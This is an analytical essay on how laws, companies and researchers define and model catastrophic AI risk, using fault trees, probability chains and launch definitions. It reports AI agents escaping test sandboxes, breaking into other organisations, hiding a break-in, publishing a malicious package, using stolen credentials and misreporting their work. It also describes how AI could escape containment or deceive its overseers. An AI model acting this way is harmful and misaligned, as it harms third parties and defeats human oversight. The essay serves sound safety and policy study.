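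Both California and New York started with a higher number. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives the threshold as more than 100 people, and the Assembly's September 2025 analysis gives it as more than 50. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's original act set it at 100 or more. Halving the number probably changed little, since few of the disasters that worry legislators would hurt between 50 and 100 people. The wording on causes could matter more. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, New York's earlier bill required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions, which is much harder to show than a material contribution.

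California's thresholds may also last longer than they should. The state's Department of Technology must review each year how the law defines "frontier model" and the developers it covers, but it doesn't have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", and inflation will slowly lower the real value of the $1 billion threshold. Starting in 2028, New York's new AI office can recommend changes to any part of that state's act.

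The EU's AI Act defines *systemic risk* without a numerical threshold for harm. Such a risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with both the European and the Californian rules, sorts these risks into cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation includes campaigns to undermine elections, which can build up over months without killing anyone. California's single-incident rule would exclude most of these campaigns.

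### What the companies count

OpenAI uses a much higher threshold for its own decisions. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The legal framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, mentions 50 deaths or $1 billion. The two thresholds differ by a factor of roughly a hundred.

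OpenAI requires more than severity before it tracks a danger closely. The harm must also be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available around 2021. And it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising this framework, so the wording may change. In September OpenAI was still using it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. (The model has nothing to do with the Indian risk classification of the same name.)

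Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no numerical threshold for "catastrophic risk" and expressly declines to adopt a statutory definition. It uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It comes closest to a figure in a footnote on new biological and chemical weapons, which concerns events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

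The companies can't count the deaths a model might cause before they release it, so they turn these severities into tests of what the model can do. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for instance, if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline.

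The fixed dates matter because if each company compared its new model with last month's best, every model would add only a little, and none would ever cross the threshold. California addresses the same problem differently. Its law doesn't count information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, unless the other source is itself a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model's advice on nerve agents by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice.

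### Four invented cases

Suppose that each of these events were a foreseeable result of releasing a frontier model:

1. A man follows the model's expert advice on making a nerve agent and kills 60 people in a railway station.
2. The model, acting without supervision, attacks a payments company and destroys $2 billion worth of property.
3. A small group uses the model to design a virus as a weapon, and the resulting pandemic kills 20 million people.
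4. AI systems gain permanent control of the world's armies and economies. Nobody dies and everyone is comfortable, but no human can ever remove them.

| Wording | 60 deaths | $2 billion cyberattack | 20 million deaths | Permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | No | No | No | Only if "comparable" to a tenth of humanity dying |
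| Future of Life Institute | No | No | Not if civilisation recovers | Yes, if humanity's potential includes governing itself |
| California and New York | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through property losses above $1 billion |
| EU systemic risk | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, own threshold | No | No | Yes | Not without huge economic damage |
| Anthropic | No | No | Yes | Probably |

The pandemic, which would kill about 0.25% of humanity, counts as a global catastrophe under one of the two scholarly definitions but not the other. This is a reason to define the term in any grant call that uses it.

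The answer under the American laws is clearly yes all three times, but small changes to the facts would reverse it. If the man in the railway station had used the model's advice to build an ordinary bomb, the risk would fall outside the definition, because explosives aren't on the list of weapons and a human was in charge. The cyberattack would also fall outside it if a criminal gang had closely directed the model. If the model had carried out 40 unrelated attacks costing $50 million each, no single incident would reach the $1 billion threshold. If the virus had escaped from a laboratory doing legitimate vaccine research, lawyers could argue about whether it was a "weapon". OpenAI's legal framework avoids this last problem by covering both attacks and accidents.

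A company with a "no" in the table may still address the danger. Safeguards that stop a model from causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage will often stop it from causing two billion. OpenAI and Anthropic also have other policies for lesser harms.

### Is losing control a catastrophe in itself?

The wordings differ on the fourth case, and adjusting their numbers can't remove the difference. Barrett and Baum assume that losing control is not catastrophic in itself, because much discussion of superintelligence effectively does the same and because it is a reasonable place to start. Neither reason is an argument that the assumption is true, and they don't claim otherwise.

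The threshold affects both the estimated risk and how work on the AI's goals can reduce it. In their model, a catastrophe requires a superintelligence that gains a decisive advantage and then acts unsafely. If the chance that it gains the advantage is 10%, and the chance that it then acts unsafely is 30%, the risk of catastrophe is 3%. If losing control already counts as a catastrophe, the risk is 10%, and work on the AI's goals can lower it only by making the AI less inclined to take control or to keep it.

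One argument for the assumption is that the people in the invented example are alive, healthy and comfortable, and it's hard to point to anyone who is worse off. Most people have never had any noticeable influence on the course of history. Humanity as a whole has arguably never been in control either, since nobody chose the First World War or climate change in the way that a person chooses a career.

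Some of these futures might also be very good. Barrett and Baum mention that a superintelligence could help with other global catastrophic risks. A definition that treated every loss of control as a catastrophe would include a case where an AI took control and thereby prevented a nuclear war. Barrett and Baum also raise the possibility that the superintelligence itself has moral value, in which case human interests aren't the only ones to weigh.

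On the other side, philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness depends on the master's will. By this standard, humanity would lose something important by living at an AI's discretion, even if people lived comfortably and the AI never misused its power. This argument will not persuade people who value self-government only for its results.

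The results may be bad too, because nobody could correct a mistake. If the AI's rule had a one-in-1,000 chance of turning harmful each year, the chance of it staying benign for 1,000 years would be about 37%. This doesn't show that AI rule is worse than human rule, which carries yearly risks of its own, such as nuclear war. But people can sometimes get rid of a bad government, and in the invented case they have permanently given up that option.

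There is also a practical problem, and for a drafter it seems to me the decisive one.

When people lose control of an AI, they can't tell whether it is benevolent or is waiting to do harm. By the time its actions show which, nobody will be able to respond. So even someone who fully accepts Barrett and Baum's assumption has good reason to treat loss of control as something to prevent in its own right.

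One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". A permanent takeover would very likely raise those odds, so the threshold can cover it without anyone having to decide whether a takeover is bad in itself.

California's legislators name loss of control among the possible catastrophic risks in their findings, alongside hacking and biological attacks. But under the statute's definition, a model that evades control counts only if more than 50 people are hurt or more than $1 billion of property is damaged or lost. A bloodless takeover of the world would therefore qualify, if at all, only because of the property lost.

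The phrase "loss of control" needs its own threshold, because it can describe anything from a program that won't shut down to the end of human government. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face had evaded control in the ordinary sense, but that was not a global catastrophe. A workable clause might cover any event after which humanity as a whole can no longer direct or shut down its most powerful AI systems and has no realistic prospect of regaining that ability. Someone would have to judge whether that prospect exists, but existing laws already require a similar judgment about what is "foreseeable".

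### What low and high thresholds cost

A low threshold includes disasters that have little to do with the end of civilisation. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused roughly $10 billion of damage, ten times California's threshold, without using frontier AI. An office responsible for every comparable event could spend all its time on them. OpenAI sets a high threshold for this reason, as it wants the most severe risks to get attention in proportion to their size. The argument resembles the one for a narrow field and has the same weakness, which is that a team that looks only at the worst outcomes may miss what it could learn from smaller ones.

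If the threshold is high, there may be no past disasters to learn from. Suppose AI disasters that killed more than 50 people happened once a year, and each tenfold increase in deaths made them ten times rarer. Regulators would then wait about 100 years for one that killed more than 5,000. No one could learn from human extinction, because no one would survive it.

Singer and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that governments that act early may entrench policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma, because the law makes companies disclose their evidence about risks and lets public bodies check it.

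The law can do this partly because it has a second, lower threshold for reporting. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control that injures even one person. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

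If a model escapes its developer's control without deceiving or injuring anyone, the escape can still go unreported. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, and an AI law could similarly require a report of every escape. Drafters could then set the threshold for catastrophe as high as is appropriate and still have incidents to study. How much small escapes reveal about a large one is uncertain, since a system capable of taking over the world might behave quite differently from one that can only break into a company.

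## Deriving sub-problems from a fault tree

After deciding what counts as a catastrophe, a drafter has to split its prevention into parts that different people can work on. If they just list whatever measures come to mind, they have no way to notice what is missing. Barrett and Baum worked backwards from the catastrophe using a fault tree, a type of diagram engineers have long used to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The pair had already used one, with a colleague, to study how the US and Russia might inadvertently start a nuclear war.

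### Building a tree

1. Write the event you want to prevent at the top. Analysts call it the *top event*.
2. Ask what must be true for it to happen, and write those conditions underneath.
3. Join the conditions with AND if the event needs all of them, or with OR if any one is enough.
4. Do the same for each condition, until the ones at the bottom are specific enough for somebody to work on.
5. Cross out the conditions that nobody can affect. Each of the others is a sub-problem.

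For the small firm that worried about embezzlement, the top event is that the bookkeeper empties the account. This requires that the firm has a bookkeeper AND the bookkeeper is dishonest AND the bookkeeper can get the money out. If every payment needs a second signature, the bookkeeper can get the money out by forging it OR by relying on a partner who signs without reading.

Removing any one of the three conditions joined by AND makes the theft impossible, but teaching the partner to read what he signs removes only one of the two routes joined by OR, so a forger can still get the money.

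Analysts also use *event trees*. According to the glossary of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a fault tree traces a failure back to its causes, while an event tree starts from a single event and maps what might follow. An event tree could show, for example, what might happen after thieves steal a model. A fault tree better suits a catastrophe-based definition because the definition starts from the outcome.

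Each fault tree has only one top event, so a definition that covers several kinds of catastrophe needs several trees, or one very general tree that gives little detail about any of them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps separate pathways for six risks, including cyberattacks, sudden loss of control and gradual loss of control, and uses each map to identify safety measures. Barrett and Baum drew one tree, for a superintelligence that emerges from a takeoff.

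### The six conditions in ASI-PATH

The Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model (ASI-PATH) is a fault tree whose top event is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. This happens only if a seed AI takes off and becomes a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage, and the superintelligence then acts unsafely. Each of these two conditions requires three further conditions, so the catastrophe requires all six.

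| Condition | Point of dispute | Matching part of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence from takeoff is possible | Whether physics allows it, and whether humans are clever enough to start it | None |
| Someone creates a seed AI | How and when | Preventing launch |
| Containment fails | Whether anything can hold a superintelligence | Preventing a decisive advantage |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | What safe goals would require | Goal safety |
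| The AI does not make its own goals safe | Whether very intelligent minds tend to become cooperative | None |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | Whether anyone could threaten an AI that powerful | None, on a strict reading |

The definition's three parts cover three of the six conditions. Omitting the first condition does no harm, because nobody can change whether superintelligence is possible. Researchers can still learn more about whether it is, which would help a funder decide how much to spend on the other five conditions.

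The fifth condition is harder to classify. Some writers have suggested that a sufficiently intelligent mind would become altruistic on its own, partly for reasons of game theory. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro disagrees, and gives the example of a machine built to play chess well, which might hoard the world's resources to play a better game. If the outcome depends only on the nature of intelligence, people can do nothing about it. If it depends on how designers build the AI, they can work on it, and Barrett and Baum classify a design in which the AI acquires safe goals during takeoff as goal safety. In that case, the fourth and fifth conditions differ only in whether somebody planned the improvement.

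Barrett and Baum's definition omits deterrence, which means convincing an AI that a harmful act is against its own interests without changing its goals. The definition first covers measures that prevent a superintelligence from *using* its advantage to cause a catastrophe, which would include deterrence, but then adds "i.e., goal safety", which excludes it. Bostrom argues that nobody could deter an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, the omission doesn't matter. A drafter who is less sure can delete "i.e., goal safety".

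The tree also doesn't quite match the definition, because it has a condition that someone *creates* a seed AI, while the definition is about *launching* one. A laboratory that built a seed AI but never switched it on would meet the tree's condition without launching it. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) closed this gap by requiring that the seed AI also start to improve itself.

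### The lower layers

Three of the six conditions have further layers beneath them.

A seed AI could be a new design, a software copy of a human brain, or something else. New designs include an AI with roughly human abilities in all respects, a specialist that is good at AI research and poor at most other things, and a partial imitation of the brain. Copying a whole brain requires scanning it, translating the scan into a digital model, and running the model, so the fault tree joins these steps with AND. Blocking any one step would block this route, but developers could still take another.

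Containment has two stages. Takeoff limits keep an AI from improving itself into a superintelligence, and superintelligence containment keeps an existing superintelligence from gaining a decisive advantage. Takeoff can be *hard* (too fast for people to intervene) or *soft* (slow enough that they can). Either kind can come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. Superintelligence containment fails if the developers never install it or if the AI escapes, for example by persuading its guards to release it or by pretending to malfunction.

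The part of the tree on goals is the most tentative. Barrett and Baum distinguish attempts that rely on mathematical proof before launch, attempts to train the AI towards safe goals during a soft takeoff, and anything else. Each can go wrong in five ways, either before or during takeoff: nobody makes the attempt, the theory is mistaken, the implementation has a bug, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. That makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 places in the tree where more safety research could help, though not necessarily equally. For example, it is relatively easy to persuade developers to attempt a proof before takeoff, but there may be no time to repair a bad theory once takeoff has begun.

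Barrett and Baum then add five interventions to the tree, with arrows to the conditions that each might influence.

| Intervention | Where it acts in the tree |
|---|---|
| Boards that review risky research | Creation of a seed AI, and failure to install containment |
| Encouraging safety research | Human attempts at safe goals |
| Enhancing human abilities | Limits on a soft takeoff |
| Confinement, meaning restrictions built into the AI | Escape from containment |
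| Enforcement, meaning AIs that stop other AIs | Escape from containment |

The interventions are examples, and the arrows do not show all their effects. The arrows go to the lowest conditions in the tree because an intervention may work well on one branch and badly on another. For instance, a review board might stop a partial imitation of the brain, which could need a large dedicated project, but overlook an AI that emerged from existing computer networks.

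### AND or OR?

It is easy to confuse AND with OR in a fault tree, and the error can matter more than any of the numbers. For example, Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail *or* if superintelligence containment fails, but in the next sentence they explain that an AI gains a decisive advantage if it takes off *and* nobody contains the result.

If two safeguards each fail 40% of the time, independently, the chance that both fail (AND) is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The chance that at least one fails (OR) is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6), or 64%. The AND version fits the definition of containment, because a superintelligence that stays confined hasn't gained an advantage over anyone.

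Sometimes nobody knows whether a fault tree should join failures with AND or OR. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of measure that developers could build into a seed AI before takeoff: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction, and a catch-all for anything else. Any one of these might be enough. For example, an AI that accepts correction might not need safe goals at the start. Or the AI might need all four, since safe goals are useless if they change during takeoff. If each measure has an independent 30% chance of failing, the whole effort has a less than 1% chance of failing if any one measure is enough, and a 76% chance if all four are needed.

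Barrett and Baum mark such joins "AND/OR?" in their diagram and suggest giving each possibility a probability. They also regard which combination of measures an AI needs as one of the key uncertainties. Ten years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes the same difficulty, reporting that people still dispute both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the values to put into them.

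### From the tree to a number

The definition's three parts give a short formula for the risk:

**risk = P(launch) × P(advantage, given launch) × P(catastrophe, given both)**

The formula still includes the conditions that the definition leaves out. The chance that takeoff is impossible lowers the second factor, because a launched AI then couldn't gain the advantage that way. The chance that the AI improves its own goals, or that something deters it, lowers the third factor.

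With made-up values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, the risk is 12%. Halving any one factor halves the risk, so which sub-problem to prioritize depends on the resources each reduction would take.

Baum and colleagues used a disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel to assign probabilities to the full tree. They set the probabilities of three of the six conditions to 1 for convenience and estimated the other three from what each man had written.

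- *Containment.* Bostrom fears a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. Goertzel expects an AI with bad values to give itself away before it can lie well enough to hide them. Baum and colleagues put the chance that containment fails at 0.6 on Bostrom's view and 0.5 on Goertzel's.
- *Human attempts at safe goals.* Bostrom thinks human values are much harder to give an AI than simple goals such as counting grains of sand. Goertzel thinks they are only somewhat harder to learn than other complicated things. The chances of failure are 0.9 and 0.4.
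- *The AI's own correction of its goals.* Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, because changing them would make it less likely to achieve them. Goertzel thinks that superintelligent minds may converge on similar values. The chances that the AI fails to make its own goals safe are 0.95 and 0.5.

Multiplying gives a risk of 0.51 for Bostrom and 0.10 for Goertzel. Baum and colleagues gave more weight to Goertzel on the first two points and to Bostrom on the third, and arrived at 0.25. They warn that this estimate could be wrong by orders of magnitude and is probably too high because it assumes that somebody will certainly create a seed AI.

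They sided with Goertzel on deception partly because the AIs of 2017 were far from able to outwit people with a web of lies. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 tried to conceal the break-in, which is some evidence against that judgment. But people found out, as Goertzel would have predicted.

In the paper's other calculation, giving both men equal weight on every point gives a risk of 0.26, but averaging their final answers, 0.51 and 0.10, gives 0.31. The results differ because the first method treats the three disagreements as separate, so Bostrom could easily be right about deception and wrong about values, while the second treats them as one disagreement in which either Bostrom or Goertzel is right about everything. The truth is probably somewhere between these two assumptions. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence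 Research and Development Process*, advise that when experts start from different fundamental assumptions, it can be better not to combine their estimates.

### When one cause moves several factors

The same problem arises when something affects several factors at once. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, one where companies and countries race to build superintelligence and one where they are calm and careful.

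| | Launch | Advantage, given launch | Catastrophe, given both | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3325 |
| Calm | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0195 |
| Average of the two rows | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.176 |

The averages of the first three columns are the values used earlier, and their product is 0.12. But the true risk is the average of the last column, 0.176, which is almost 50% higher. An analyst who asked three experts for one factor each and multiplied their answers would therefore underestimate the risk, even if every expert gave the correct average.

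The mistake is treating 0.3 and 0.5 as conditional probabilities. A launch is more likely in a race, so learning that one has occurred raises the chance that the world is in a race from 50% to 59%. Learning that the AI then gained a decisive advantage raises it to 88%. The correct second factor is therefore about 0.34 and the third about 0.65. With these values and 0.8, the formula gives 0.176.

In this example, the race accounts for 94% of the risk. Reducing the chance of a race from 50% to 25% would cut the total risk to about 0.098. Such work doesn't fit neatly into any one of the three sub-problems because it lowers all three factors. A funder with a separate budget for each sub-problem might therefore never pay for it.

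Shared causes can also push factors in opposite directions, in which case multiplying the averages overstates the risk. Timing may be one such cause. Barrett and Baum note that creating a seed AI earlier could make the takeoff slower and easier to contain, but would leave less time to design safe goals. Suppose early and late launches are equally likely. With an early launch, the chance of a decisive advantage is 0.2 and the chance that catastrophe follows is 0.7. With a late launch, the chances are 0.4 and 0.3. The averages, 0.3 and 0.5, multiply to 0.15, but the true risk given a launch is 0.13.

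Baum and colleagues note that strict confinement makes containment less likely to fail but may also cut the AI off from the people whose values it is supposed to learn. With Goertzel's numbers, if confinement lowered the probability of containment failing from 0.5 to 0.4 but raised the probability of the AI failing to learn those values from 0.4 to 0.5, the overall risk would not change.

The usual remedy is to estimate the risk separately for each possible future and average the estimates, but this works only for shared causes that somebody has thought of.

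### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides a similar danger differently. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, focused less on rapid self-improvement or on one AI dominating the world. His argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them succeed, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science or military strategy. He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true.

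| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Nearest factor in the three-part formula |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Launch |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Launch |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | Catastrophe, through the AI's goals |
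| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Launch and catastrophe |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Advantage |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Catastrophe |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the total to more than 10%.

Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%, is enough to double the final probability. Few people could justify choosing 40% over 46% on any of these questions. Carlsmith reported that when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

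The comparison with ASI-PATH shows how much a division depends on its author's assumptions. Carlsmith's list has no separate condition for containment, because he expects the contest to continue after people start using the systems. He thinks several smaller failures would probably come first, and governments and companies might respond with recalls, regulations or bans. His fifth premise also covers cases where many AIs take power between them. In ASI-PATH, one or more superintelligences first gain a decisive advantage and then use it.

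In his last premise, Carlsmith treats an unintended and permanent loss of power as very likely to be a catastrophe in itself, whereas Barrett and Baum assume that it is not one. A funder who accepted Carlsmith's view but used Barrett and Baum's tree would have the wrong top event.

### Does multiplying many stages make risks look small?

Yudkowsky thinks arguments of this form tend to produce estimates that are too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a forecast by Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one, which made the nomination about 2% likely. Once Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

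Yudkowsky finds three mistakes in such arguments:

- People don't adjust enough for the earlier stages. Someone who really imagined Trump winning for months would have to suppose that their whole picture of the election was wrong, and would then expect Trump to keep winning.
- People forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome, so that some of the stages aren't necessary.
- People avoid extreme probabilities. If nobody dares to say 95%, then listing enough stages can make anything look unlikely.

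The race example is a small instance of the first mistake. By the time an AI has a decisive advantage, much has already gone wrong, and more will probably go wrong afterward.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), AI safety researcher Nate Soares applies the objection to Carlsmith's report. He notes that a person who answers "50%" at every stage gets a total of about 1.5% with six stages and 12.5% with three. He also suggests listing what must go right for humanity to survive, because it is too easy to require a long chain of events for disaster and none for survival.

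Joining the conditions for catastrophe with AND can give a very different risk estimate from joining them with OR. Suppose someone thinks catastrophe needs six things, each 70% likely given the ones before. The risk is then about 12%. If the same person instead thinks *survival* needs six things, each again 70% likely given the ones before, then missing any one of them means catastrophe, and the risk is about 88%. Both lists can sound reasonable. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short reference entry, describes Carlsmith as joining the conditions for catastrophe with AND and Soares as joining them with OR.

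Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He accepted that his total was a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 even if some of the premises were false. He also reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because he deliberately kept them consistent. His better reply is that a short list of premises can mislead too. Some events have many requirements, and an analyst who leaves them out will overestimate the risk.

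In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith also doubted that a list of requirements for survival was any safer. Humanity might survive even if AI arrived soon, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the alignment problem, so late arrival and a better research community would be requirements only in some futures. He saw no obvious shared cause linking the difficulty of alignment to the date AI arrives. He thought the premises were more likely to be connected through the evidence, because a group of thinkers who turn out to be right about some of them are more likely to be right about the rest. The puzzle about Bostrom and Goertzel involves the same kind of connection.

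Jeff Kaufman replied because Yudkowsky had cited his estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work as an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that his probabilities *were* conditional on the earlier stages, and that he had left out other routes because one was far more likely than the rest. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he agreed that people can misuse the method, but he wanted to see more cases in which people had tried it, and whether it had helped, before anyone called it a fallacy. One participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. This is only an anecdote, but Yudkowsky's case against the method also rests on very few examples.

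The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so the objection can only be to how people choose the numbers. The three mistakes are worth checking for, and a formula with three factors is less prone to the third than one with six. But correcting them won't settle the disagreement about AI. Using Carlsmith's own three-premise version, Soares put the probabilities at 85%, 95% and 95%, for a risk of 77%, about 15 times Carlsmith's estimate.

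### Using the tree without the numbers

Some researchers would rather not multiply probabilities at all. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) notes that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes, so experts asked for a probability often give their best guess. He recommends using other tools for dealing with uncertainty alongside such estimates.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) departs further from the method. It considers fault trees and chains of probabilities but uses two other methods instead. The first maps who is supposed to control what and looks for ways their actions could be unsafe. The second looks for danger that builds up through ordinary variations in how people work, without any particular control failing. Suppose the staff who monitor an AI get busier each month and read its logs a little less carefully. There is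 no single day when oversight fails, so a fault tree with a box marked "oversight fails" could easily miss the problem.

A fault tree can help define AI safety without the probabilities that a risk estimate needs. Barrett and Baum thought that even without probabilities, their tree could help people communicate, find the main uncertainties and decide which early signs to watch for. A funder reading a grant proposal can use the tree to ask which condition the project would make less likely and what else would still have to go right.

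## Restraint on building and launching advanced systems

Restraint is the most direct way to prevent a catastrophe, because an AI can't hurt anyone if nobody builds or runs it. In the three-part formula, restraint lowers the first factor, the chance of a launch. But a company does many things with a model before the public sees it, and anyone drafting a restriction has to decide which of them count as a launch.

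### Where a launch begins

A company first trains a model, saving copies called *checkpoints* along the way. It tests some of these and then the finished model. Its staff start using the model, often to write code for the next one. Public release comes last and may happen in stages. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra only to businesses, to give them time to fix security flaws, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

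Barrett and Baum don't define "launch", but they seem to mean the moment when someone starts running a seed AI, because they separate the safety measures that developers build in beforehand from those that developers take during takeoff. That moment could happen inside a company, so defining launch as public release would miss the event they feared.

Real incidents support the same conclusion. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened during the kind of security test that the company runs before releasing a model. The model was told to find a piece of secret information on another machine and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic had also left off the safeguards that it adds to public models, to measure what the models could do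 without them.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes. It needed an email address to register and thought it needed a phone number to get one, so it looked for money to buy a number. When this failed, it found a free email provider and published the package. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), 15 real systems installed the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems.

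| If launch begins with | Incidents covered |
|---|---|
| Public release | None |
| Use by the company's own staff | None, unless testing counts as use |
| Testing of the finished model | At most three, since one involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Any running of the model, including checkpoints | All four |

The last answer covers everything, but companies run these tests to find out whether a model is safe to release. If testing counted as a launch, and a launch required evidence of safety, nobody could collect that evidence.

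A drafter can avoid the circle by attaching different conditions to different stages. Before a test, for instance, the developer might have to show that the test machines have no route to the internet and that someone is watching the model live. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. But testers sometimes want a model to have internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access, and the model again took unauthorised actions. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 such actions, two of them by an OpenAI model. The 19 included attempts to create fake online identities.

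One workable definition is that a launch occurs when a system can first affect anything outside the computers set aside for it, or first helps to build a more capable successor, whether or not its developer intended this. All of these incidents would then be launches, four of them accidental. The second condition covers the seed AI. It also matches the advice in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* to halt development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research.

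Training in a sealed environment would not count as a launch under this wording. A drafter may still want to restrict such training, because someone could steal the model once it exists.

### Who could say no

| Measure | Who decides | On what evidence | How evasion might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review board | Experts chosen by a funder or government | A research plan | Papers or products from projects the board never saw |
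| Company threshold | The developer | Its own tests | Reports by staff or resident outside evaluators |
| Licence | A government agency | Tests by the agency or independent auditors | Unlicensed products, whistleblowers, incidents |
| Limit on computing power | One or more governments | Records of chips and how companies use them | Missing chips, unexplained demand for electricity |
| International agreement | The governments that sign it | Inspections and intelligence | Hidden data centres, obstruction of inspectors |

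*Review boards* are Barrett and Baum's own example. They model these on the US Department of Health and Human Services' review of risky biomedical research, which helps determine whether the department funds a project and what safety procedures the researchers must follow. An AI board could similarly disallow projects, move money towards safer ones, and issue guidelines on what to publish. However, the biomedical review has power over researchers who want the department's money, whereas AI companies raise money from investors and could ignore a board that had no legal authority. The board would also have to judge from a plan how dangerous a system would be.

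*Company thresholds* are already in use, but crossing one doesn't necessarily stop a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how the company released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections despite its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that before the release, when OpenAI could not rule out that the model was at this level, it paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

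A few weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October and could complete more difficult tasks without help than earlier models could. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

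This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a product for safety, but weaker evidence of restraint on building. OpenAI had to train the model before it could discover the problem, and it then turned to future models that it expects to be even more capable. It came closer to restraint on building after the Hugging Face break-in, when it stopped much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, the journalist Seetharaman reported.

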